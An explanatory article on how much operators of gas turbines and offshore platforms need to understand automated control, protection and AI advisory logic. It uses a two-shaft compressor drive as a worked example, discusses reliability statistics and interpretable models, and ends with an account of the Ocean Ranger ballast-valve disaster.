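# Operator understanding of automated decision logic in turbines, offshore platforms and other safety-critical plant

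## What does an operator need to understand about an automated system?

Gas turbines, offshore platforms and power stations run mostly under automatic control. Computers measure pressures, speeds and temperatures many times a second, move valves, block unsafe commands and stop machines that go outside their limits. Operators, meaning the people on shift rather than the company that owns or runs the plant, supervise this automation. They choose targets, respond to alarms and take over when the automation fails or meets a situation its designers did not foresee. To do this, they need some understanding of the system's decision logic, which is the set of inputs, criteria, limits and priorities the system uses to choose an action or a recommendation.

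Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked how deeply an operator needs to understand an automated system. Software that learns from data has made the question harder to answer. A gas turbine on an offshore platform is a useful example. It drives the export compressor, which pushes the platform's gas into a pipeline to shore.

### The turbine and its layers of automation

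The turbine has two shafts. The gas generator is on one shaft and consists of an air compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine that extracts enough power to drive the air compressor. The hot gas then flows through a power turbine on the other shaft, which drives the export compressor. The two shafts are not mechanically connected, so the power turbine settles at the speed where the power it receives equals the power the export compressor absorbs.

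The control system, meaning the automation that keeps the process at its targets in normal running, acts on this machine mainly through the fuel valve. *Surge Control and Dynamic Behavior for Centrifugal Gas Compressors* (Kurz, White and colleagues, 2015) describes a common arrangement in which the operator selects a discharge pressure and a transmitter measures the actual pressure. When the pressure drops, the controller admits more fuel, the power turbine and compressor speed up together, and the pressure recovers. In this mode, the fuel and the load determine the speed, and the operator does not choose it.

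Other considerations bear on the same valve. Woodward's *GTC200 Gas Turbine Control for Generator or Compressor Applications* (2004), the manual for a commercial controller of two-shaft turbines, shows how a typical design settles the matter. On a compressor drive, five calculations run side by side, and each produces its own fuel demand. They start from the power turbine's speed, the exhaust temperature, the air pressure inside the gas generator, a start-up ramp, and an acceleration schedule that caps the fuel so that the turbine never receives too much at once. A selector passes on the lowest of the five. The controller then compares that figure with a floor, the deceleration schedule, which keeps the flame alive when the load suddenly falls away, and takes the higher. Last in line, a shutdown command can cut the fuel regardless. In one expression:

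fuel = min { shutdown, max [ floor, min ( speed, exhaust temperature, air pressure, start ramp, acceleration cap ) ] }

The shutdown term is zero when a shutdown is active and otherwise too high to matter. In the example machine, the operator's pressure target acts through the speed term, which controls the machine for most of the load range. Near full load, the exhaust-temperature term can become the lowest, and the machine then stops following the pressure target. The operator can change that target, but engineers set the temperature limit and the two schedules in service software. Some plants add model predictive control above loops like these. This software repeatedly forecasts the process and picks the best permitted next moves, so targets change automatically.

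Conditions and timers control the turbine's start. Before the starter motor turns, Woodward's controller checks that no shutdown is outstanding, the exhaust is below 204 °C, the fuel valves are shut, the speed targets are at minimum, and any further conditions the company has wired in are met. Logic that blocks or forces an action unless stated conditions hold is called an interlock. With the factory settings, the starter then purges the machine by blowing air through it for 20 seconds, the igniters have 10 seconds to establish a flame on gas fuel, and the gas generator has 60 seconds to reach its idle speed of 6,000 revolutions per minute. After a 20-second warm-up, the power turbine has another 60 seconds to reach rated speed. If the machine misses the deadline for flame, idle or rated speed, the controller shuts it down and displays a message naming the failed step. The operator gives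 the start command and can stop the machine, but the timings are set in the configuration. The company can set the purge, for instance, anywhere from 5 to 3,000 seconds, so an operator who knows one turbine's start-up may be wrong about another's.

The export compressor brings a hazard of its own. A centrifugal compressor can hold back the pressure in the pipeline only while enough gas flows through it. Below that flow the gas runs backwards, the discharge pressure drops, the compressor recovers, and the cycle starts again. This is surge, and the forces it puts on the rotor can wreck the machine. The surge controller takes in pressure and temperature on both sides of the compressor, together with the flow, and works out how far the operating point lies from the surge limit. As Kurz and colleagues define it, the surge margin is

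margin (%) = 100 × (operating flow − surge flow) / operating flow

with both flows at the same speed. A compressor passing 100 units of gas that would surge at 90 has a margin of 10 per cent. When the operating point reaches a protection line set some distance short of surge, the controller opens a recycle valve, which sends gas from the outlet back to the inlet and so keeps the flow through the compressor up. Where two valves work in parallel, one might open at a margin of 10 per cent and the other at 9. Operators influence all this through the pressure and flow they call for; the protection line itself is normally an engineer's setting.

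A trip is an automatic emergency stop. Woodward's controller has 175 numbered event slots, and the configuration assigns each one an action, ranging from no response to an alarm to a shutdown that cuts off the fuel. By default, one failed exhaust thermocouple raises an alarm, and three adjacent failures shut the turbine down. Woodward tells users not to change some shutdowns, including those for overspeed and exhaust overtemperature. It also requires an overspeed device that is completely independent of the controller, because a controller fault could cause the overspeed. On a platform, a safety instrumented system provides this separate protection by automatically bringing the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. The machinery-protection standard API 670 also recommends a surge detector separate from the controller for critical centrifugal machines, according to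 Control Global's *Fine points of compressor surge control*. After a trip, the operator can silence the horn, look up which event came first, and reset the system once the cause has gone, but overriding the limit is not part of the operator's job.

An advisory system sits on top of these layers. It is software that recommends or predicts but leaves the action to a person. Suppose that the one on this platform reads vibration, bearing temperatures and exhaust temperatures, compares them with patterns from years of past data, and warns that a bearing fault is likely within three weeks. The operator can call for an inspection, reduce the load, or do nothing. The hazard lies in the operator's judgement. They may wrongly ignore the warning, or they may show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it against other evidence.

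### A load reduction that nobody ordered

An operator needs to understand four separate things: the physical process, the rules of the automation, its current state and next action, and the limits beyond which it fails. Operators draw on all four to explain, for example, why a machine slows down and export flow falls on a warm afternoon when nobody has changed the pressure target and no alarm has sounded.

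An operator first needs to understand the physics of the plant. Warm air is less dense, so the turbine takes in less of it and produces less power before the exhaust reaches its temperature limit. With less power, the compressor can slow down. The pressure it can generate falls with the square of its speed, so a 5 per cent loss of speed reduces that pressure by about 10 per cent. The pipeline holds so much gas that its pressure stays nearly the same for some time, and the compressor's operating point therefore moves towards surge. An operator who understands this will expect the recycle valve to open, and will know that recycled gas uses turbine power without reaching the shore.

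Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) rank knowledge of the process first in *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a report that the Norwegian assurance company DNV prepared for Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator. They argue that when an operator has to recognise trouble from raw measurements, insight into the process is in most cases far more valuable than insight into how an AI algorithm works. They add that even an expert can miss small deviations. The ranking is convincing for detecting trouble, because the process is the only source of evidence that does not pass through the software's reasoning, but it is less convincing for deciding what to do next.

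An operator needs to know the rules the system uses to choose between competing demands. Suppose the lowest fuel demand sets a turbine's fuel valve, and on a warm afternoon the lowest demand comes from the exhaust-temperature calculation. An operator who does not know the rule will probably raise the pressure target, see no effect, and raise it again. When the air cools in the evening, the temperature limit stops restricting fuel, and the turbine accelerates towards a higher target than anyone intended. Combined Cycle Journal's *Troubleshooting Speedtronic Mark I and II control systems*, on an older family of turbine controls, also notes that staff who do not know how a system should behave cannot recognise abnormal behaviour.

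An operator who knows every rule can still misread a slowdown, because different states of the automation can produce the same one. The temperature limit may be holding the fuel back, or a predictive controller may have lowered the target. To tell these cases apart, the operator needs current information about which calculation governs the fuel valve, how much surge margin remains and whether the recycle valve is about to move. Some turbine controls show the active channel on the operator's screen. Alarms are a poor substitute because temperature limiting counts as normal operation, and Woodward's factory settings even disable the high-exhaust-temperature alarm while keeping the shutdown at a higher level active. Havtil, summarising a study of automated drilling by the research institute SINTEF, asks for clear information about the state of the system, presented so that people can anticipate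 its future actions. On a turbine, the next action may come from a different layer of the automation than the one that caused the slowdown. For example, gas that recirculates through the recycle valve can heat up, and a high discharge temperature can itself cause a trip. *Improvements to a Centrifugal Compressor Surge Control System* (Martin and Patrick, 1998) describes a compressor with a 14-megawatt gas turbine on which engineers had to modify the surge control, partly to reduce shutdowns of this kind.

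The automation itself may also be wrong. It acts on the measured exhaust temperature, and that measurement can drift. Woodward's controller compares each thermocouple with the average and flags one that strays, but if several drifted upwards together, the average would rise with them and the controller would limit fuel unnecessarily. Downward drift would be worse, because the controller would allow too much fuel. Kurz and colleagues warn that a compressor can surge under even the best controller if the flow transmitter is slow, and they call for instruments that respond within about a tenth of a second. Woodward also notes that a badly set deceleration schedule can hold the fuel valve open while every other loop computes minimum fuel. The rule would be working as configured, so an operator who trusted it would look for the fault in the wrong place.

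### Mental models, situation awareness and two kinds of disclosure

Psychologists distinguish between the mental model an operator brings to a situation and the situation awareness the operator has to build during it. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why. It includes the physics, the rules and the known limits, and it changes slowly, through training and experience. Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, and it can go out of date within a minute. Operators need a mental model to know which readings matter, and they need current readings because even an excellent model can mislead them if the machine's condition has changed. A supervisor who no longer follows the process closely enough to detect a failure or take over is "out of the loop".

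Markussen and colleagues use this division to distinguish explainability from transparency, which much writing on AI treats as synonyms. Following the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, they define explainability as the ability of an AI system to express the important factors behind its performance in a way that people can understand. It gives the grounds for an output after the fact and supports the operator's mental model of how the system works, when it will work and when it will not. They define transparency as functionality that gives users appropriate information about the system's own picture of the situation and its planned actions. It works in real time and supports situation awareness.

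On the example machine, a line on the screen reading "fuel limited by exhaust temperature, recycle valve opens in about 40 seconds" would be transparency. An account, after the shift, of which vibration readings led the advisory system to predict a bearing fault would be explainability. The distinction matters because a company can buy one without the other. A fault predictor that explains its past warnings in detail may show nothing of what it is computing now, and a display that shows every active loop does not explain why the loops have that order of priority. DNV wrote these definitions for AI, but both fit conventional control equally well, including the load reduction that nobody ordered, which involves no AI.

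Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* that engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses. In human factors, it describes a system that people can see into, so that its goals, activities and inner workings are visible. In teleoperation, computer network design and mobile communications, it describes a system that people see through, because it is so well made that it seems not to be there. They suggest "apparency" for the first sense, a term that Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978, but they mostly use "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" themselves.

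Seeing-through design, in which the operator doesn't notice the automation, has respectable uses. Skraaning and colleagues cite electronic stability control in cars, which corrects a skid without telling the driver how and saves thousands of lives a year. They also caution that showing everything can overload an operator. The platform's surge controller partly follows the same approach. When the operating point creeps over the protection line, Kurz and colleagues want the intervention to be unnoticeable, as though the compressor could run at any flow, however low. That is good control for the pipeline, but an operator trying to work out where the export gas has gone must first discover that the controller intervened. A specification that calls only for "transparent automation" could therefore produce either a screen full of explanations or no screen at all, depending on how the department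 reading it interprets "transparent".

### When nobody wrote the rule

Every rule described so far is written down somewhere, so people can look up, teach and test the answer to a question about the logic. If the exhaust-temperature limit cuts the load, an engineer can find the limit in the configuration, and if a colleague changed it last week, the old and new versions differ by one number. The logic is still difficult, because few operators could remember 175 events and their site-specific settings, and the five fuel demands can interact in ways that surprise the people who tuned them.

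Machine learning can remove that assurance. Engineers choose the data and the form of the model, and a training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match past examples. In a large neural network, none of these numbers is a readable rule such as "warn if bearing vibration exceeds this value at that speed". Markussen and colleagues write that the relation between input and output may be neither entirely understandable nor predictable to the user. Skraaning and colleagues note that AI developers also design some models to be interpretable, and use after-the-fact explanations for opaque ones. A short decision tree, for instance, learns its thresholds from data, but people can read them afterwards.

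The limits of an opaque system are also hard to know. Companies usually have plenty of data from normal running but very little from the faults and accidents the advisory system is meant to predict. When the turbine enters a condition absent from the training data, the software may still produce a confident-looking output, and Markussen and colleagues stress that this can happen without an alarm. A failed thermocouple, by contrast, triggers a numbered event.

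Updates can also make the operator's knowledge outdated. After retraining, the same vibration on the same bearing can produce a different warning, although nothing on the turbine has changed and no engineer decided on a new criterion. The operator's mental model, built over months of watching which warnings came true, now describes the previous version. An overhaul or a change in operating procedure can also alter the machine while the software stays the same, so that its predictions gradually become unreliable. Markussen and colleagues conclude that training people to keep accurate mental models becomes increasingly difficult when systems change over time.

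Skraaning and colleagues distinguish three depths of comprehension that a future plant could aim for. Full comprehension is a deep functional understanding of the automation's inner workings. Minimal comprehension leaves the automation invisible. Attainable comprehension, between the two, gives operators the means to form a simplified rationale for the decisions of an otherwise opaque system. For the fuel-valve logic, full comprehension is a reasonable goal for a trained operator, because the logic fits in one expression. For the fault predictor, attainable comprehension is probably the most that anyone can promise, and a simplified rationale may be wrong in the very cases where the operator needs it. In 2024, DNV expected petroleum companies to use AI initially for generating documents and source code, and in the short term also for advisory applications like the fault predictor, where the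 operator decides whether to act on an opaque prediction. It did not expect AI in the industry's safety functions in the near future.

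## How do the stakes differ between a recommendation engine and a safety-critical controller?

Millions of people use opaque software every day and come to no harm. For example, the recommender on a film or shopping site predicts what each visitor will like from earlier visitors' choices, and hardly anyone needs to know how. The same kind of model could predict bearing faults on the platform's turbine, or even control its fuel supply. The table compares a recommender with the turbine's automatic control and protection on six points. It also includes the fault predictor, which lies between them.

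| | Film or shopping recommender | Turbine control and protection | Bearing-fault predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of an error | A dull film, an unwanted purchase | Lost export, a wrecked rotor, fire, injury | A needless inspection, or a bearing that fails in service |
| Reversibility | The visitor picks something else | The crew can restart after a trip but cannot undo damage | Full, until the bearing fails |
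| Time to correct it | No deadline | Fractions of a second to minutes | Days or weeks |
| Who bears the harm | The visitor and the seller | People on the platform, and the company | People on the platform, and the company |
| How often outcomes reveal errors | Up to millions of times a day | Constantly for pressure control, very rarely for protection | A few times a year, if someone inspects |
| Person between output and effect | Always | Nobody, for valve movements and trips | The operator, provided that a warning appears |

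*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes severe enough to count as harm, so severity determines whether an error is a safety matter. Risk is the expected loss from an error, which a company can calculate when it knows the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities themselves. A designer can aim for good average performance when errors fall below the harm threshold, but above it a good average is not enough, because a plant encounters only a few dangerous situations and any one of them may go badly.

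Varshney and Alemzadeh put media recommendation and web advertising below the threshold. They accept that a biased job advertisement might eventually leave someone in worse-paid work, but they treat such harm as delayed and hypothetical. This line is debatable, since small harms to millions of people add up. The recommender's rich feedback would not reveal these harms, because clicks show what people choose and not whether the choice did them any good.

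A recommendation engine needs human checks less than a turbine controller does, yet it has one on every output, because nothing happens until the visitor clicks. The turbine's fastest actions, such as surge control, have no such check because nobody could react in time. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that software can pass doubtful cases to a person only when the time scale is long enough. At the scale of milliseconds, the only option is a device that stops the operation in a reasonable manner, like the dead man's switch on a train.

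### A million outcomes a day, or two a year

The difference in feedback determines what a track record can show. Suppose a recommender gets feedback on a million suggestions a day and a tenth of them are poor. After one day, the company running the site can estimate that error rate to within about 0.06 percentage points.

Now take a protective function on the turbine that has to act twice a year. The company wants to show from experience alone that its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed, is below 1 per cent. If the true probability is p and the demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a value below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the company needs a run of successes so long that a function with a 1 per cent failure probability would achieve it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

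0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 demands without a failure, which would take about 150 years, while the recommender collects 299 outcomes in 26 seconds. Statisticians approximate the calculation with the "rule of three", which puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability at roughly 3/n after n failure-free trials.

Many protective functions have to meet stricter targets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, used in assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. By the same formula, 99 per cent confidence in that figure would take about 46,000 failure-free demands, or 23,000 years at two demands a year.

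A single failure increases the number of demands required. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after repairing the fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assume that the repair changed nothing, than to discard the record and start counting again. In the turbine example, one failure raises the required total from 299 demands to 473, or almost 240 years.

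A company can try to shorten the wait by pooling records from several turbines. A fleet of 150 identical turbines would produce 300 demands in one year. However, *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that the simple calculation assumes every run has the same probability of failure. Turbines with different settings, wear and software versions do not meet that assumption. Even a very large record can miss a rare, fatal situation. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a car on autopilot that failed to brake for a tall white truck under a bright sky. The crash caused the first known death in more than 130 million miles of automated driving.

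Simulation is faster still, since a computer can generate 299 demands in an afternoon. But *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each simulated case to occur with the same probability as in real operation. For the turbine, someone would have to know how often a sudden loss of load coincides with, say, a sticking valve or a drifting sensor, and nobody has good data on those probabilities.

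### What else can support a safety claim

Where the logic is simple enough, proof is the strongest substitute for experience. In the turbine's fuel expression, an active shutdown sets one input to the final minimum to zero, so the fuel demand is zero whatever the other calculations produce, even in situations that have never occurred. The same argument would hold if a neural network supplied one of the other terms. The proof does not cover a valve that sticks open or a sensor that never triggers the shutdown, so a company still has to test the physical parts.

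Evidence about how engineers developed the software can add to the record in a less obvious way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) builds on the idea that good development practice gives confidence that faults are rare, from which an assessor can infer a low probability of failure. Let a be the probability that the software has no faults at all, and q its probability of failure on demand if it does have some. Then

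chance of n demands without failure = a + (1 − a)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second part shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not. If a is 0.9, the chance of surviving any number of demands is at least 90 per cent. Failure-free operation before the system enters service gives some confidence that the second part will stay well above zero. The paper proposes experiments to validate this theory but does not report that they succeeded. The reasoning suits fixed logic better than a learned predictor, which everyone expects to be wrong some of the time, so a is close to zero from the start.

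Testing removes many faults, but it cannot show that none remain. Markussen and colleagues explain that there are usually too many possible combinations and sequences of inputs to try them all, and that software that has run for years without trouble could still fail on a combination it has not yet received. Some AI systems also give different results when engineers repeat a test with the same inputs.

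Independent protection lowers the reliability that must be demonstrated for any one system. If the control system drove the turbine towards overspeed once in ten years, and a separate trip failed once in a hundred demands, an unprotected overspeed would occur about once in a thousand years. This calculation is valid only if the two systems do not fail from the same cause.

Engineers can review the logic before operation, and operators can question its outputs during operation if they have time to act. The operators' checks depend directly on how well they understand the logic, and safety standards give these checks only limited credit. But they may be the main check on software that leaves the action to a person.

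### Advice on a plant

DNV treats the fault predictor as safety-related even though it moves no valves. Markussen and colleagues apply that term to five kinds of programmable system: safety, control and monitoring, advisory, planning, and condition-monitoring systems. They include all five because wrong information can lead to a wrong operational decision, which can lead to an accident. Havtil's *AI on the fast track*, a summary for the industry, repeats the definition. This engineering category does not correspond to the legal risk classes for AI.

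Advisory software can contribute to an accident indirectly. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may use it to justify less frequent maintenance or equipment tests. Suppose a fuel shut-off valve sticks about once in 50 years and only a test reveals it. With yearly tests, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance that it is stuck when needed is about 0.5/50, or 1 per cent. If the company uses the software to justify testing every two years instead, the chance doubles to 2 per cent, even though the safety system itself has not changed.

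Advice allows time for a second opinion, and that time can be calculated. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues study the control rooms of power grids, railways and air traffic, where industry plans to use AI assistants that recommend actions to a human decision-maker. Each decision has a "Last Time To Decide", the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. On a power line, the operator must act before heat expands the cable so far that an automatic device disconnects it. If the platform's predictor expects a bearing to fail in 21 days, and a replacement takes 12 days to arrive and two to fit, the operator has seven days to question the warning before any further checking risks the bearing failing before it is replaced.

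Having a person review an advisory system's output protects against false alarms but not against missed faults, which are the more dangerous error. When the predictor misses a fault, the operator has no warning to question and has to notice the problem from other evidence.

The stakes of a wrong prediction depend on the plant. In *The future of condition based monitoring*, Oldfield, McMonies and Haig (2022) compare wind farms with nuclear submarines. A wind farm has many turbines and few people near them, so a company may accept some wrong predictions if maintenance improves overall. A submarine has little spare equipment and a crew on board. An offshore platform is more like the submarine in both respects. Oldfield and colleagues consider control errors generally more acute than maintenance errors, but find the same weaknesses in how people and machines interact. They want operators to see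 how a model forms its recommendations and to be able to override them.

According to Markussen and colleagues, few established standards cover advisory and planning systems, and the requirements for checking their software are not particularly strict. That is hard to justify once such a tool influences maintenance intervals or how heavily a machine is loaded. If the company classifies the tool as safety-related, it must at least ask what would happen if the tool were wrong.

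### Why AI may enter control before protection

DNV also finds that the threshold for AI is lower in control functions than in safety functions, even though control functions act on the turbine continuously and safety functions may act only twice a year.

Havtil's regulations are based on the assumption that control functions will sometimes fail. They require barriers, meaning independent technical, operational or organisational measures that stop a fault from becoming an accident. Strict software development standards, such as IEC 61508, apply to the safety functions among these barriers but not to the control system, so its supplier can choose processors, operating systems and development methods fairly freely. However, unless the supplier has developed a control function to a safety standard, the company must assume that the function will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than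 once in ten years.

A safety function requires far more confidence than a recommendation engine. Assessors treat the probability that its software will fail as negligible compared with random hardware failures, rather than calculating it, because the standards prescribe such demanding analysis, design and testing. Markussen and colleagues concede that this simplification is open to criticism, but they know of nothing better. A learned model would have to meet the same requirements, and using one would bring little benefit because most petroleum safety functions follow simple logic, such as closing a valve if the pressure exceeds a limit.

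On the example machine, a neural network could replace the pressure controller while the fuel selector and the independent overspeed device stay in place. Its errors might waste fuel or cause needless trips, and Markussen and colleagues advise training such a model to stay away from the trip limits. This arrangement protects people only if the independent measurements can detect every dangerous state the network might cause and the plant has a safe state to move to. Stopping the turbine is safe, but a drilling rig that relies on thrusters to hold its position cannot safely switch them off, so it needs a second, independent means of control. Where such measures cannot reduce the risk enough, the supplier has to develop the control function itself to a high standard, an approach that Markussen and colleagues call typical of critical systems in aviation, cars and railways.

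In a December 2024 report, DNV expected AI to reach control functions in the longer term, for example in lifting, drilling and well control. It thought autonomous systems would come first where they could do little damage, such as in underwater vehicles and drones. The threshold for using AI is lower still in systems that affect only the continuity of production. Even in protection, DNV could imagine adding AI to safety functions that only a person can start today. It also warned that growing automation makes some control functions critical in themselves, which weakens the assumption behind the lower threshold.

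### When does a decision need an explanation?

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that stakes alone do not determine whether people need an explanation. It holds that a system can do without one if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust its decisions. Its examples are advertising servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Failures in collision avoidance can kill people, so its exemption has to come from validation.

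"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that explanation becomes necessary when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty. A sensor system may not know exactly where a missile is, but it can calculate the size of its error, which nobody can do for a danger that the designers left out. Safety is one of the paper's main examples, since engineers can almost never test a complex system completely or list all the ways it may fail.

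The turbine's overspeed trip seems to qualify for the exemption. Engineers understand the hazard well, the rule is a single speed limit, and an explanation would arrive too late to affect the trip. But the 150-year calculation shows that experience on one platform cannot validate the trip, so validation has to come from the simplicity of the rule, the testing of the hardware and the independence of the device. The exemption covers only the decision to stop, and the operator still needs to know what caused the trip before restarting the machine.

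The fuel selector's logic is old, well tested and easy to trust, but an operator still needs to know that the exhaust-temperature limit is holding back the fuel before deciding whether to raise the pressure target. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask only whether people can accept a system's output without an explanation, but an operator on shift must also decide what to do next, so even a perfectly reliable system has to show its state. The fault predictor meets neither of their conditions for doing without an explanation, because its errors can be serious and it has encountered few real faults.

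*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) rejects the usual remedy for an opaque model in high-stakes use, which is to add a second model to explain it. An explanation that matched the original exactly would make the original unnecessary, so any useful simplification must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it misleads in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which. Even when the two models agree, they may use different inputs. Rudin wants designers to use interpretable models instead, whose own calculations serve as the explanation.

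Rudin rejects the standard objection that interpretable models predict less accurately, calling it a myth for data with meaningful, well-organised inputs. She draws on work to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, which used messy records, including some cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more from being able to interpret the results, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. This is one team's experience, but predicting grid failures is more like running a turbine than Rudin's better-known examples from parole and bail are.

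Bearing temperature, oil pressure and vibration at the shaft's speed are meaningful inputs in Rudin's sense. Rudin's definition of an interpretable model also includes models that obey a physical constraint, such as that a hotter bearing, all else being equal, never lowers the predicted risk. A readable model would also help the operator add outside knowledge. If the crew changed the lubricating oil yesterday and the model doesn't account for the change, the operator can see the omission and give the warning less weight, or more.

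The case for interpretable models is harder to make for raw vibration signals. Oldfield and colleagues describe a neural network for gearbox faults that processes segments of the signal much as other networks process images. Rudin agrees that deep learning has large advantages with images, and that interpretable models can require more computing, expertise and time. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that interpretable models may be less accurate on standard measures, but consider the loss worthwhile because people can find and remove patterns that would fail in service.

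Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require suppliers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This would suit the fault predictor, because the company could see how much accuracy it gained by accepting an opaque model. The case for a ban is weaker for a network inside the control system, because the turbine's overspeed trip works regardless of why the network made its choice, while a person kept in prison by a faulty score has no equivalent protection.

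Later work has developed both positions without settling the matter. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) go further than the earlier paper and claim that designers can "pretty much always" find a model that is both accurate and interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin wrote with other colleagues, criticises review papers for still confusing explaining a black-box model with designing an interpretable one. On the other side, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) takes up Doshi-Velez and Kim's call for rigour. It reports technical shortcomings that have since emerged in several explanation methods and argues that researchers should make claims that evidence could refute.

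Suppose the fault predictor's explanation attributes a warning to rising vibration, and a technician opens the bearing and finds it worn. The warning was right, but the model may still have reacted to something else, such as the exhaust temperature. To test the explanation, an engineer has to rerun the same data with the vibration reading set to normal. If the warning remains, the explanation was wrong.

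## What happened in accidents where operators misread the control logic?

An operator can misunderstand the automation for years without anyone noticing, because nothing tests their understanding while the automation works. An accident can expose the misunderstanding, since investigators then examine the equipment, the logs and the training records. On a drilling rig that sank in 1982, the crew probably made a manageable fault fatal because they misunderstood a valve. At a power station in 2021, the people in the control room could do very little, however much they understood. In three other cases, the operators' understanding mattered less than on the rig but more than at the power station.

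### The rod that opened the valve

The Ocean Ranger was the world's largest semisubmersible, a drilling rig that floats on submerged pontoons. On 14 February 1982 it was drilling for Mobil off Newfoundland when a severe storm arrived. The rig capsized at about three the next morning, and all 84 people aboard died. The main accounts are *Capsizing and Sinking of the U.S. Mobile Offshore Drilling Unit Ocean Ranger* (1983), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and *The Loss of the Semisubmersible Drill Rig Ocean Ranger and its Crew* (1984), by the Royal Commission on the Ocean Ranger Marine Disaster. Investigators for both had no survivors to question, so they relied on former crew members, radio traffic overheard by people on nearby vessels, and what divers found in the wreck.

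Operators keep a rig of this kind level by adjusting the water in its tanks. The Ocean Ranger had 32 tanks in its two pontoons, 24 of them for ballast water. The ballast operator worked in a room inside one of the rig's columns, about 28 feet above the sea, at a panel engraved with a diagram of the tanks, pipes and valves. Pressing "open" activated a relay, which opened a solenoid valve (a small electrically operated air valve) under the panel. Compressed air then pushed the large ballast valve open against a spring. Pressing "close" released the air, and the spring shut the valve. If either the electricity or the air supply failed, the springs closed every valve.

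The ballast valves could also be operated without the panel, by using brass rods to push the solenoid valves open by hand. The owner's electrician had the shipyard make the rods during construction so that he could test the air system before the panel was in place. The rods stayed in a box behind the console, with no drawing or instructions. Pushing a rod in opened the ballast valve, and pulling it out let the valve close.

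Each valve had a red light for "closed" and a green light for "open", which lit only when the valve was completely closed or completely open. The green light worked through the relay, which a rod bypassed. The Royal Commission's description of the circuit gives these combinations:

| State of the ballast valve | Red light | Green light |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, panel powered | On | Off |
| Opening, for 20 to 40 seconds after the operator presses "open" | Off | Off |
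| Fully open through the panel | Off | On |
| Fully open through a rod | Off | Off |
| Any position, panel without power | Off | Off |

Two dark lights could therefore mean a moving valve, a fault, a dead panel or a wide-open valve. The rig's owner, ODECO, had specified an indicator showing which way a valve was moving, but the installed panel had none.

At about 19:00, a window in the Ocean Ranger's ballast control room broke and seawater came in. Crews normally left the window's hinged metal cover open. People on a rig eight miles away overheard the Ocean Ranger's crew talking about a wet panel and electric shocks, and then about valves on the port side opening by themselves. By 21:45 the crew were saying that everything was normal, and at 22:00 Mobil's foreman told his superintendent ashore that all the equipment was working. The NTSB concludes that the rig was listing by about five degrees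 at most by then. The next sign of trouble was a distress call at 00:52, which reported a severe list. At 01:30 the crew went to the lifeboats.

At some point that night, somebody pushed 18 brass rods into the solenoid valves. A notebook suggests that whoever did this misunderstood what the rods did. In it, Bruce Porter, who had become a ballast operator two months earlier, had recorded what he learned from Donald Rathbun, the senior ballast operator on the night of the sinking. Porter wrote that a rod would close a valve that had stuck open, but it would actually open the valve or hold it open.

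If Rathbun still believed this in February, the crew's actions make sense. They had seen valves open on their own and wanted them shut, so they pushed in the rods, and every rod opened another path for water. The panel would not have shown them the mistake, because no green light came on above a valve that a rod had opened. In the NTSB's reconstruction, the crew instead used the rods to pump water out and left the wrong valves open. They may have known what a rod did but lost track of which valves were open. Nobody can establish which account is right. The commission says only that the misunderstanding "may have had serious implications", but the Lloyd's Market Association (2025) notes in its summary of the findings that the crew's own action clearly caused the sudden list towards the bow.

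Once the bow was down, the remaining equipment made the crew's task harder. The pumps were at the stern, and beyond a list of about 11 degrees they could no longer empty some of the forward tanks. The tank gauges were accurate only when the rig was level, and the gauges for the port tanks were on the starboard side of the room. Waves then reached the openings of the anchor-chain lockers in the forward columns. The lockers had no covers, pumps or flood alarm.

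Better understanding of the control panel would very probably have saved the rig. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Response to the Ocean Ranger Disaster* quotes the commission's conclusion that the rig and its crew would have survived if the crew had closed the window covers, shut off the electricity and air to the panel, cleaned up and gone to bed. But switching off the panel in a storm looks safe only to someone who knows that the springs will then shut every valve. The NTSB similarly reasoned that the electrical fault alone could explain the extra water in the tanks only if the crew had left the panel powered. It also thought that properly trained people could have corrected a steady list of 10 to 15 degrees, even though the only quick method was to flood fuel and drill-water tanks at the stern.

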